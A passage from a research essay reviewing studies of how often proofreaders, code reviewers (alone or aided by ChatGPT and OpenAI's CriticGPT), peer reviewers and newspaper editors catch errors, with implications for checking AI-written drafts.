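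The checker didn't make "role-out" any harder to see, so the strong students must have looked less carefully at text without a coloured line under it. They seem to have assumed that unmarked text had few errors, which in Lijo's model is a reason to stop checking sooner. Today's checkers miss fewer errors than Word did in 2003, but they also give people more reason to trust unmarked text, so it is unclear whether people now catch a larger or smaller share of the errors the checkers miss. Readers of a polished AI draft may similarly take the absence of typos as a sign that other errors are rare, although Galletta's experiment didn't test that.

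### From planted errors to AI drafts

The experimenters planted errors far more densely than they occur in most AI drafts. Shafto's passages had one about every 15 words, and the life of Al Gore had one every five or six lines. Readers who keep finding errors have reason to keep looking. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that making faulty questions more common led people to catch a larger share of them. The detection rate for meaning errors is therefore probably lower than Shafto's 39% in a draft with one wrong dose in several pages, at least for readers with similar skill and the same instructions.

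These studies may underestimate what professionals catch. The participants were mostly students, with some older volunteers and online workers, and nobody depended on their corrections. A professional proofreader or a clinician reading notes in her own specialty might do much better. The closest evidence comes from *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017), in which graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both fields. Some questions contained a wrong word, such as one about the US state where the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were actually searching for gold. The students were fooled less often in their own field, but expertise didn't ensure that they used what they knew. They still missed some errors even when the researchers bolded and underlined the wrong word. These results may not carry over to a doctor signing a note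 about a patient she has just seen, since the students were only answering quiz questions.

The kind of error matters more than either of these points. Readers could usually detect Shafto's meaning errors using the passage and a little common sense, and the story errors contradicted facts that many participants knew. None of the experiments included anything like the wrong dose in the Ortega note. If readers caught only 39% of meaning errors when the evidence was in front of them, there is no reason to expect them to do better with an error like that unless they can check the prescription.

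## What code reviewers find, alone and with an automated reviewer

Programmers review each other's work as part of their job, so studies of them are a better test of what professionals catch than most proofreading experiments, which use students. In a *code review*, one or more colleagues read a proposed change to a program, comment on it and often ask for revisions before accepting it. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, calls the proposed change a *pull request*.

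Researchers sort the defects reviewers find into two kinds. A *functional defect*, or bug, makes the program do the wrong thing. A *maintainability defect*, which some papers call an evolvability defect, makes the code harder to read or change but doesn't affect what the program does. Reviewers typically report about three maintainability defects for every bug, and some people have concluded from this that reviews are poor at finding bugs.

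### Three maintainability defects for every bug

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) made the ratio well known. It covered nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software and 23 reviews by students on a university course. The reviewers found 388 defects at the company and 371 on the course, and 75% of these did not affect what the software visibly did. Excluding false alarms, maintainability defects made up 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students'. If anything, these figures understate the share of maintainability defects, because any defect that could have been either kind was counted as functional.

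Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, found nearly the same ratio by comparing the code that developers submitted with the code that reviewers finally accepted, rather than by counting comments. Of the more than 1,400 changes they classified, between 69% and 81% concerned maintainability, depending on the sample. Counting changes avoids some errors, since developers ignored 7 to 35% of the review comments and made 10 to 22% of the changes without being asked in a comment. But the two projects they studied were unusually diligent. Beller and colleagues looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review every change, and only these two did.

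The 75:25 ratio does not compare surface errors with deep ones, although it looks like Shafto's result, with reviewers tidying the code and overlooking what it does. A maintainability defect is often harder to see than a misspelling. In the company reviews, only about 10% of the maintainability defects concerned layout, such as indentation and blank lines. About a third concerned names, comments and other documentation, and 55% concerned the structure of the code. One structural defect is code that does the same job as code elsewhere but is written differently. A reviewer can't notice the duplication without knowing the rest of the program, and Mäntylä and Lassenius point out that a junior developer may find it impossible to spot. Some bugs, such as a missing check for an empty value, are visible to an experienced reader in a line or two.

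### The dispute over whether reviews find bugs

In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of Microsoft reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability. Despite the title, they argue that reviews often fail to find bugs serious enough to block a change. Because reviews also take developers an average of six hours a week, they say companies should use them more selectively.

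Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post written in reply, calls the 15% figure misleading because it doesn't measure the detection rate. Reviewers may find plenty of bugs and also write many comments about other things. The post adds that if each review had four comments on average, more than half of the reviews would have mentioned a defect. That estimate is slightly too high. If each of four comments has an independent 15% chance of being about a defect, 48% of reviews mention one, and fewer do if comments about defects cluster in the same reviews. The objection to the 15% figure is still correct, and it applies equally to the 75:25 ratio.

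Suppose a program contains 300 maintainability defects and 50 bugs, and reviewers find 75 of the maintainability defects and 25 of the bugs. Three quarters of their findings concern maintainability. But they have found only 25% of the maintainability defects and 50% of the bugs, so they are twice as good at finding bugs. More generally, if the program contains *n*ₘ maintainability defects and *n*_b bugs, and reviewers find them in a ratio of 3 to 1, their detection rates are related by

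*r*_b / *r*ₘ = *n*ₘ / (3*n*_b).

Reviewers are therefore better at finding bugs whenever the code contains more than three times as many maintainability defects as bugs.

That may well be usual, because programmers tend to test code before they submit it. The students in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study had run automated tests, and the company's developers had tried out their new features. Testing removes bugs but not maintainability defects. If the program in the example had contained 100 bugs before testing, reviewers of the untested version would have found 50 of them at the same detection rates, and the maintainability share of their findings would have fallen to 60%.

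But the ratio is compatible with reviewers being either good or bad at finding bugs, because neither Mäntylä and Lassenius nor Beller and colleagues counted the defects that reviewers missed. Entropic Thoughts cites a 2003 book according to which review finds an additional 60% of defects with 15% more time. That figure measures detection, but it doesn't distinguish bugs from other defects.

### Studies with a total to divide by

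Researchers usually estimate the detection rate of code review as the share of all known defects, found before or after release, that reviewers caught. In the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in the 1970s, reviewers caught 82%, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). The true rate was lower, because the total leaves out defects that nobody ever found. Fagan's process was also much more rigid than today's, with formal meetings for which reviewers prepared in advance.

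Reading speed seems to matter a good deal. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) gives figures for an organisation where programmers first checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects. Their colleagues then inspected it at just over 200 lines an hour and found 68%. In Lijo's model of checking, spending three and a half times as long would raise a detection rate of 14% only to about 41%. If the model is roughly right, the colleagues must have had some other advantage, such as not sharing the programmers' assumptions about what the code did.

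Neither of these figures separates bugs from maintainability defects. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) sorts by kind 187 bugs reported in 28 open-source projects after the code had passed review. About 51% were semantic, meaning roughly that the program did something other than what its programmers intended. This share of the misses has the same weakness as a share of the findings. Semantic bugs may make up so much of the list because reviewers overlook them or because most bugs are semantic.

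*Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues, 2005) comes closer to comparing detection rates. The researchers looked for defects in software, mostly from the phone company O2 Germany, using reviews, tests and bug-finding tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. Reviewers found 152 defects, 112 (74%) of which affected only maintainability. The results looked different when the researchers divided by the number of defects that all three methods found.

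| Kind of defect | Found by all methods | Found by reviewers | Reviewers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes the program | 37 | 13 | 35% |
| Gives a wrong result | 26 | 13 | 50% |
| Affects only maintainability | 613 | 112 | 18% |

On these figures, the reviewers' detection rate for bugs was two to three times their rate for maintainability defects, much as in the invented example. But the totals come from five projects, and the reviewers read only one, a program of about 3,000 lines. The tools scanned all five, which were up to 58,000 lines long, and found 501 maintainability defects. Most of the defects that the reviewers appear to have missed were probably in code they never saw. In the project they did read, they found every kind of defect that the tools found, and they mainly fell short on unused variables, noting one where the tools found seven. Their detection rate for maintainability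 defects may therefore have been far higher than 18%, and possibly higher than their rate for bugs.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* by planting 48 issues in 12 small programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of noughts and crosses. About two thirds to three quarters of the issues concerned maintainability, to match what reviewers find in practice, and the rest were bugs. The 29 participants had an average of 11 years of programming experience, and all were professional developers except one former developer who had returned to university. Without help, they found a median of 50% of the planted issues.

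Developers showed no statistically significant difference in how often they found bugs and maintainability defects. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that reviewers overlook bugs in particular, but it is weak. With only 48 issues spread over seven types, the estimates are so imprecise that the odds of finding a logic error could be several times lower than the odds of finding a documentation error. The researchers also left out layout problems, because formatting rules differ between projects, and bugs that would crash the program, because they would have been too easy to find. The experiment therefore can't show whether reviewers catch surface errors more often than deep ones. It does show that experienced programmers miss about half of the less obvious faults, even when they read a few hundred lines at most and can run the code.

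### Starting from an automated review

Tufano and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to find out whether software could direct reviewers to faults they would otherwise miss. Developers completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review but told the developers that software had produced it.

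| | Working alone | Starting from ChatGPT's review | Starting from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With ChatGPT's help, developers reported about four more issues per review but did not find a larger share of the planted ones. Two experienced developers who had not taken part rated the seriousness of the issues from 1 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues, 1.8 for the other issues people found alone, and 1.6 for the other issues ChatGPT raised. The two raters agreed only moderately but rarely gave opposite ratings. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automated review led people to find more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones.

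Developers who were given ChatGPT's review added very little to it. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had found half of the remaining 58%, as they did when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. Instead they kept nearly everything ChatGPT had written and mostly commented on the same lines, which explains why their reviews covered fewer different lines. ChatGPT's review had the same effect as the spelling checker in Galletta's experiment, where strong students looked less carefully at text that the checker had not underlined.

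The developers spent as long on the task as they did without help, so they were not simply stopping early. They used the time to read ChatGPT's comments and check them against the code. They were no more confident in the result than when they worked without help. As one remedy, the researchers suggest showing reviewers the automated comments only after they have submitted their own.

Developers who started from the complete review kept essentially all the planted issues it listed, so people will report a serious fault if software points it out. But ChatGPT's review missed more than half of the planted issues, including a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal, and it made people less likely to look for what it had missed.

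### OpenAI's critic models

To build a better reviewer, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 on code with known bugs. This was their main critic model, CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. To make the bugs harder to find, they also had to check that an existing critic model missed each one at least once in three attempts. Contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the model to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

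CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the test programs. They spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code and look things up. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons.

The 63% figure is less useful because raters judged overall quality, including style, and not only whether a critique found the bug. The natural errors were also all ones that an earlier rater had noticed, so they can't show whether the critic finds errors that people overlook.

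McAleese and colleagues tested for exactly those errors by running a critic over ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive critique could lead a contractor to see a problem that isn't there. Still, the critic helped people find hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI had collected to train its models. The first annotator had noticed nothing wrong with those answers, and an empty edit likewise shows only that the editor noticed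 nothing wrong.

The price was a large number of invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues found that a critic is more likely to mention a real bug the more claims it makes, and more likely to make something up as well. They could adjust the balance by having the model write 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

*s* + λ*h*,

where *s* is a predicted quality rating and *h* is the number of passages the critique complains about. Raising λ selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more false alarms. The team did not know which value would be best for training, since a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time or, worse, leads her to "correct" something that was right.

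Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as the model's but contained fewer invented problems. In both experiments, people mainly edited the software's list and did little searching of their own. That was harmless at OpenAI because CriticGPT caught more than the contractors would have alone. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, the software caught less, and relying on it cancelled out any benefit it brought.

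### Do people and software find the same faults?

Using both human reviewers and software should help if they tend to find different faults and people still do their own search. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, compared the two on 240 pull requests from well-known open-source projects. They read 739 comments by human reviewers, kept the 447 that recommended an improvement, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to review the same code. The model made the same recommendation as the person in 10% of cases, or 23% when vaguer comments and different solutions to the same problem are included. It did about equally badly on bugs, documentation and code cleanup, so there was no sign that it handled superficial points better.

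Crupi and colleagues inspected 292 of the automated reviewer's comments that matched nothing a person had written, and judged 115 of them meaningful, or 43% of those they felt able to assess. One identified a bug in a program that shortened two lists of web domains, one of renewed domains and one of failed ones. The line meant to shorten the failed list overwrote the renewed list instead. The human reviewers had not mentioned the bug, although all the evidence for it was in a few neighbouring lines.

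If that sample is typical, the model made roughly 470 meaningful comments that no person had made, more than the 447 that people made. Many were minor, such as a suggestion to record more detail when an error occurs. Even so, human reviewers clearly don't list everything wrong with a piece of code. The 10% figure therefore measures how far the model agrees with people, not the share of problems it detects.

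GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, November 2026) tested much newer models on *agent instruction files*, which are plain-prose files that tell a coding agent how to behave in a particular project. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and submits whole changes. The files are closer to ordinary documents than to code, because no test can show that an instruction is wrong or out of date.

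Yang and colleagues compared human and AI reviewers' comments on such files in real projects. Formatting and spelling accounted for 19.0% of the AI comments but only 2.8% of the human ones. Larger shares of the human comments concerned missing content (24.6% against 5.4%) and factual accuracy (7.8% against 2.5%). One person noticed that an instruction referred to a "public" directory that the project didn't have. These results don't fit the view that people correct only surface errors, and they show that knowledgeable reviewers can notice omissions. But the figures are shares of comments, so they don't show how many omissions the reviewers missed. In 71.9% of the 2,870 pull requests, neither people nor AI reviewers made a substantive comment on the instructions.

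The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the full project and counted how many of 1,912 valid human concerns each one raised. The best raised 3.9% and the worst 1.3%. Yang and colleagues' detailed results only partly support their conclusion that AI reviewers catch surface structure and are "structurally blind" to matters of judgment.

| Human concern | Number | Also raised by each AI reviewer |
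|---|---|---|
| Formatting and spelling | 76 | 0 to 2.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 199 | 3.0 to 5.0% |
| Missing content | 648 | 0.8 to 4.2% |
| Trivial or useless instruction | 146 | 0 to 0.7% |

The AI reviewers did almost never object that an instruction was pointless. But they were no better at repeating people's complaints about formatting than their complaints about facts. They may have had a different idea of what was worth mentioning, especially as about a third of the reviews by the lowest scorer were very short dismissals. Agreement with people can't be the whole measure here either, for the same reason as in Crupi and colleagues' study. The missed concerns did matter to the projects, however, since the authors of the files later acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed. (That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used such action as one sign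 that a concern was valid.)

Yang and colleagues cite much higher figures for ordinary code. Single tools reach 20 to 32% in one benchmark, and the strongest tool in another reaches 73 to 77%. This wide range suggests that the figures depend heavily on how each benchmark decides which faults a reviewer should find.

Planting bugs in code makes it possible to test reviewers without using human comments as the standard. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments, each with five Python functions containing one bug apiece. When the bugs were textbook slips, such as a page count that was off by one, Claude found all five every time. Other bugs were wrong only by the conventions of a profession. For example, one function taxed all of a person's income at a single rate, when a tax system with brackets taxes each slice at its own rate. For these bugs, detection ranged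 from 0 to 100%, depending on the function and the model. Five functions are too few for a general estimate. But, as with the dose in the Ortega note, nothing in the code itself reveals such an error, so any reviewer, human or automated, needs to know the rule or have it in writing.

### When AI wrote the code

Most of this research studied people reviewing code by other people. People now also review a great many pull requests from coding agents, but many others get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests by agents and by people in the same projects. Agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to be reviewed, at 71% against 65%, but in 58% of the reviewed ones, all the reviewers were AI agents. Only 8% of the reviewed ones had human reviewers alone, compared with 25% for pull requests by people. A quarter of the human comments on agents'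 work were commands to an agent, such as a request to make a change, so a human comment doesn't necessarily mean that somebody had studied the code.

Evidence is mixed on whether people review AI-generated code more closely than human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. But *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and co-authors in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. In that study, the typical pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

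*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) also found that developers made no changes of their own to about three quarters of 6,819 accepted pull requests from agents. As with unedited clinical notes, this figure doesn't show how many of the unchanged pull requests contained an error that nobody noticed. In some cases, the agent may also have made repairs after a reviewer's comment.

When people do comment on agents' code, they still raise maintainability problems more often than functional defects. The same study classified a sample of 340 human comments. Among the projects' core developers, 24.9% of comments concerned functional defects and 52.8% concerned maintainability. Among occasional contributors, the figures were 18.3% and 59.3%. Excluding questions and general discussion, maintainability accounts for 68% of the problems core developers raised and 76% of those occasional contributors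 raised, close to the range that Beller and colleagues found in 2014.

The ratio is surprisingly stable across a company's C++ code, students' Java exercises and the output of an AI agent. If reviewers reported a fixed fraction of whatever was wrong, we would expect the mix to vary between these settings. Reviewers could have settled habits about what to comment on, which would favour the surface view. Or authors everywhere may test their code before review and leave a similar mix of defects behind. Nobody has counted the remaining defects in agents' code carefully enough to tell which explanation is right.

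The ratio may also depend on how researchers sort the comments. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) used a language model to label 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests. Functional correctness was the most common theme, at 38.5%, ahead of restructuring (14%), documentation (11.4%) and style (10.3%). But this theme also includes comments about new features and changes to the program's logic, many of which would not count as reports of bugs in the older studies.

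*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers are more suspicious of code when they think an AI wrote it. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They varied the labelled passages between participants, so the same lines were seen both with and without the label.

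Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. Some participants said they concentrated more on whether labelled code was logically correct, but 20 of the 32 said they judged it by the same criteria as the rest. The extra time might still have helped, since an earlier eye-tracking study found that people who look longer at faulty code find more of its bugs. Khojah and colleagues could have checked this, because they had planted faults in all four files, but they chose not to score how many of the faults participants found.

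## What peer reviewers and fact-checkers miss

Before accepting a paper, a scientific journal usually asks a few researchers in the same field to read it and advise on whether to publish it. Unlike code reviewers, who can run the code, these peer reviewers can't rerun the study and normally have only the authors' account of it. But they have expertise that Shafto's volunteers lacked, and they know their job is to judge the research rather than tidy the prose. If people overlook deep errors mainly because nobody has told them to check the content, peer reviewers should find most of them.

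### Nine major errors in each paper

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which the medical journal *The BMJ* sent 607 of its own reviewers papers with planted errors. The three papers were genuine reports of randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. They dealt with medical records and communication, so reviewers from any specialty could follow them. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor errors of method to each paper.

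On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33%. Shafto's proofreaders caught 39% of the meaning errors in their passages. The errors are too different to compare closely, but expertise and clear instructions evidently don't ensure that a reader finds most of them.

"Major" and "minor" refer here to how serious an error was, not how visible. Even the minor errors were flaws in the method, not typos or clumsy sentences, so the experiment measures how often experts catch deep errors but not whether they catch surface errors more often. In the first report on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) counted only major errors and noted that including the minor ones made no difference to the results.

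In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. Randomisation is biased when something other than chance influences who ends up in which group. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context, probably because judging context requires knowledge from outside the paper, whereas biased randomisation is a textbook flaw and the evidence for it is in the paper.

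Arthur, in *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, similarly distinguishes a "study error", which statistical analysis of the study can reveal, from a "mental model error" in the beliefs behind the study. In this small, preliminary assessment, the journal's reviewers dealt better with study errors than with mental model errors. A mental model error can be invisible in the paper. Suppose a trial detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If half of all treatments of this kind work, a positive result is 94% likely to be right. If only one in a hundred works, it is 14% likely to be right, although the paper would read the same.

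### What training changed

Schroter and colleagues randomly divided the reviewers into three groups. After the first paper, one group attended a full day of training on what editors want and how to appraise a trial. Another received similar material by post to study alone, and the third had no training.

| | No training | Self-taught | Training day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
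| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 92% | 84% |

On the second paper, which arrived two or three months after the training, trained reviewers found nearly one more major error than untrained ones. On the third, about six months later, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' first scores and the number of comparisons. Even in the best result in the table, reviewers found only 37% of the errors. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, also concludes from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

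Training had a more lasting effect on reviewers' recommendations. For the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. The training may have made reviewers less forgiving of the errors they noticed without greatly increasing the number they noticed.

### Reviewers who had seen enough

A reviewer's report may not list every error she saw. Richard Smith, a former editor of *The BMJ*, has described another of the journal's experiments, in which he put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, one of the reviewers, replied in a letter to Times Higher Education. She had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors. It would be unfair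 to assume those three were the only errors she could find.

Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper. This could explain low scores among those who recommended rejection, but it doesn't explain the rest well. Reviewers who thought a paper was worth publishing after revision had the least reason to stop, since they would want its errors fixed, yet they found fewer errors than those who rejected it. That is partly because people who notice fewer errors are less likely to reject a paper.

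Greenhalgh's letter also shows that a reviewer can reach the right verdict without finding most of the errors. Schroter and colleagues thought all three papers deserved rejection, and about three quarters of the untrained reviewers rejected the second and third, although they had found less than a third of the major errors. This isn't surprising, because a reviewer who has a 30% chance of noticing each of nine errors, independently of the others, has a 96% chance of noticing at least one. If the paper contains a single major error, her chance is only 30%. An AI draft with one wrong dose is more like the paper with a single error. People could therefore be good at rejecting bad drafts but unreliable at correcting fairly good ones.

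Could several reviewers make up for each other's misses, as the signal view hopes that different users will? If two reviewers work independently, the fraction of errors that at least one of them finds is, on average,

1 − (1 − *p*)² − *v*,

where *p* is the average detection rate and *v* is the variance of that rate from one error to another. With an average of 30% and errors that are all equally hard to find, two reviewers would find 51%. Now suppose that three of the nine errors are easy, with a detection rate of 70%, and the other six are hard, with a rate of 10%. The average is still 30%, but two reviewers would find only 43% of the errors, and three would find 51% instead of 66%. They would mostly find the same three errors. The results for biased randomisation suggest that the real papers had some errors that were much easier than others, so a second opinion probably adds less than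 the average detection rate would lead an editor to expect.

Reviewers also differ in how many errors they find. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each of the three papers, and that the number of errors they found in the first had a standard deviation of 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 at most if everyone had been equally likely to find any given error and had found each one independently. So some reviewers were more skilled, were more thorough or kept going for longer. The least thorough may also have dropped out first. Those who left after one paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the scores on the later papers may overstate how well the journal's reviewers perform as a whole.

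### Evidence on the page, and conclusions people like

Readers can find some errors in papers without outside knowledge. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that cites a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in the report of a clinical trial. If that is an average, a typical reader noticed about two. A discrepancy is an error like the contradiction about Ms Ortega's migraines. A blog post from Bournemouth University describes a published paper in which the percentages in the table of participants' characteristics didn't add up to 100%, which any of its reviewers could have found by adding them.

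The readers had the evidence in front of them when they missed these errors, so missing sources probably don't explain everything. There is also little sign that peer reviewers neglect the content because they are busy correcting the language. The Bournemouth post warns authors that peer review doesn't catch every typo. *Keep calm and carry on* quotes a stronger remark by Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. His list of faults that don't keep a paper out of print ranges from bungled methods to trifling conclusions, and it includes "no grammar and syntax too offensive". Neither the post nor the remark is a measurement, but together they describe reviewers who let through both surface and deep errors, which the surface view wouldn't lead us to expect. A peer reviewer may see a misspelling and leave it for the copy editor, so she can miss two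 thirds of the major flaws without having corrected any surface errors.

A paper's conclusion can affect how closely reviewers check it. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment by Emerson, Warme, Wolf and co-authors at two orthopaedic journals. They sent 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper on a randomised trial, identical except that the main finding was positive in one and "no difference" in the other. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication and gave it higher marks for the same methods, but they detected more errors in the no-difference version.

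Those marks fit Hosking and colleagues' suspicion that people form an overall impression first and then judge the details to match. The experiment shows that experts' detection rates can change when the errors stay the same. A reviewer who is pleased with a finding may be less inclined to ask whether the study supports it. The experiment doesn't show that smooth writing hides errors from experts, because the impression here came from the result, not from fluent prose.

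Something similar happened by accident at *The BMJ*. Some reviewers searched the literature and found that their test paper resembled a published article. Some of them assumed that it must be good, while others realised that someone had deliberately spoiled it and looked harder. These opposite reactions are a reason to be careful about predicting how a label such as "written by AI" will affect people's checking.

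### What newspapers correct

Newspapers employ people to check facts before publication, and they print corrections for some of the errors those people miss. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text and Its Application*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections that their employer, the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, printed between 2020 and 2023.

| What was wrong | Example | Corrections |
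|---|---|---|
| Name of a person, place or organisation | Washington State for Oregon | 57 |
| Characters with the same sound | Two surnames that are both read "Honda" | 23 |
| Another word | "Sales" for "operating profit" | 41 |
| Figure with the right number of digits | 30 million yen for 35 million | 29 |
| Date | June 2020 for June 2021 | 24 |
| Number of digits | Two tons for 20,000 tons | 15 |
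| Unit or period | Per barrel for per gallon | 11 |
| A whole phrase | Sanctions on Deloitte for criticism of KPMG | 30 |
| Grammar | "11th 1st" for "November 1st" | 4 |

Most of these are deep errors. A reader can't tell which Honda is the right one, for example, unless she knows the man or looks him up. Only four of the 234 corrections, under 2%, concerned grammar. This doesn't show that Nikkei's editors catch language errors better than factual ones, because it doesn't measure how many errors of either kind they caught. Iwamoto and colleagues assume that the newspaper proofreads its articles well, which would leave few grammatical errors to correct. A newspaper also has little reason to print a correction for a misspelling that misleads nobody, so the column would contain few of them however many the editors missed.

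Iwamoto and colleagues regard the corrections as representative of the factual errors people make in writing. They preferred them to Wikipedia's edit history, where repairs of facts are mixed up with every other sort of edit. A corrections column is certainly cleaner, because each entry states what was wrong and what is right. As a sample of errors, though, it is badly skewed. Before an error can appear there, someone has to notice it, that person has to take the trouble to tell the newspaper, and she has to be able to prove it. If a newspaper makes *n* errors of some kind, the number it corrects is roughly

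*n* × *a* × *b* × *c*,

where *a* is the chance that someone notices such an error, *b* the chance that whoever notices complains, and *c* the chance that the complaint convinces an editor.

Suppose a newspaper gets 100 names wrong in a year and gives a misleading account of 100 reports. Someone who knows the right name, often the person concerned, notices half of the wrong names. Of these people, 40% complain, and nine in ten of them succeed because a name is easy to prove, so the newspaper prints 18 corrections. Only a fifth of the misleading accounts strike a reader as wrong. A fifth of those readers write in, and only a quarter of them persuade the editor, since whether a summary misleads is open to argument. The newspaper therefore prints one correction for a misleading account. Its corrections column makes wrong names look 18 times as common as misleading accounts, although the newspaper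 made 100 of each.

Those numbers are invented, but the Nikkei corrections have the pattern we would expect from such a process. Wrong names are the largest group, and 200 of the 234 corrections concern a wrong word or number, for which someone can usually look up the right answer. None of the researchers' 11 categories is for omissions. The examples all replace something wrong with something right, a form that doesn't suit a story whose fault is leaving out the other side of a dispute.

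To find out how many errors go uncorrected, researchers need a separate count of all the errors. They can, for instance, ask the people who appear in a story to check it, since those people know their own names, figures and quotations. That count would still be imperfect, because a company's spokeswoman can't say whether the reporter misread a rival's accounts, and she may call a fair but unwelcome summary an error.

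The corrections have also passed through an earlier filter. An error reaches the column only if the reporter and the editors all missed it before publication, so it tends to be harder to spot than the average error in a first draft. A test of a language model gives some idea of how much harder. Iwamoto and colleagues made about 1,100 false passages by replacing words and numbers in Nikkei articles with wrong ones of the kinds in the table. Only 75 of the results looked wrong from their form, and most of the rest took knowledge of the world to detect. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working without any sources, marked 39% of the wrong words. On a combined measure of errors found and false alarms, where 100% is perfect, it scored 52%. On 147 errors that Nikkei had really printed and later corrected, it scored 17%. (OpenAI has since released stronger models.)

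The researchers attribute the difference to real errors requiring background knowledge to detect and having more complicated patterns. Another reason may be that no editor had had a chance to remove the invented errors. An experiment with planted errors can therefore overestimate how well people detect the errors that remain after someone competent has checked a text.

Newspaper errors also differ from AI errors. Iwamoto and colleagues applied their scheme to 620 false answers from two collections that researchers use to study language models' mistakes. Of the 234 newspaper corrections, 49 involved a character with the right sound but the wrong meaning, a number with too many or too few digits, or a wrong unit. Only one of the 620 false answers had an error of any of these kinds. The models' wrong numbers usually had as many digits as the right ones, and their wrong names were often of the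 same type as the right ones, such as a different former prime minister of Japan.

Common sense is often enough to catch a wrong unit or number of digits, such as a record for the heaviest person that reads 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms. A plausible wrong number or the name of a similar politician is harder to notice, like Moses in place of Noah on the ark. If AI drafts contain the same mix of errors as these collections, an editor who is good at catching human slips will find fewer obvious errors in them. The mix may differ, because both collections consist of answers to questions, not drafts of articles, and for the larger one, researchers deliberately made a model produce false answers.

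## What people change when they edit AI drafts

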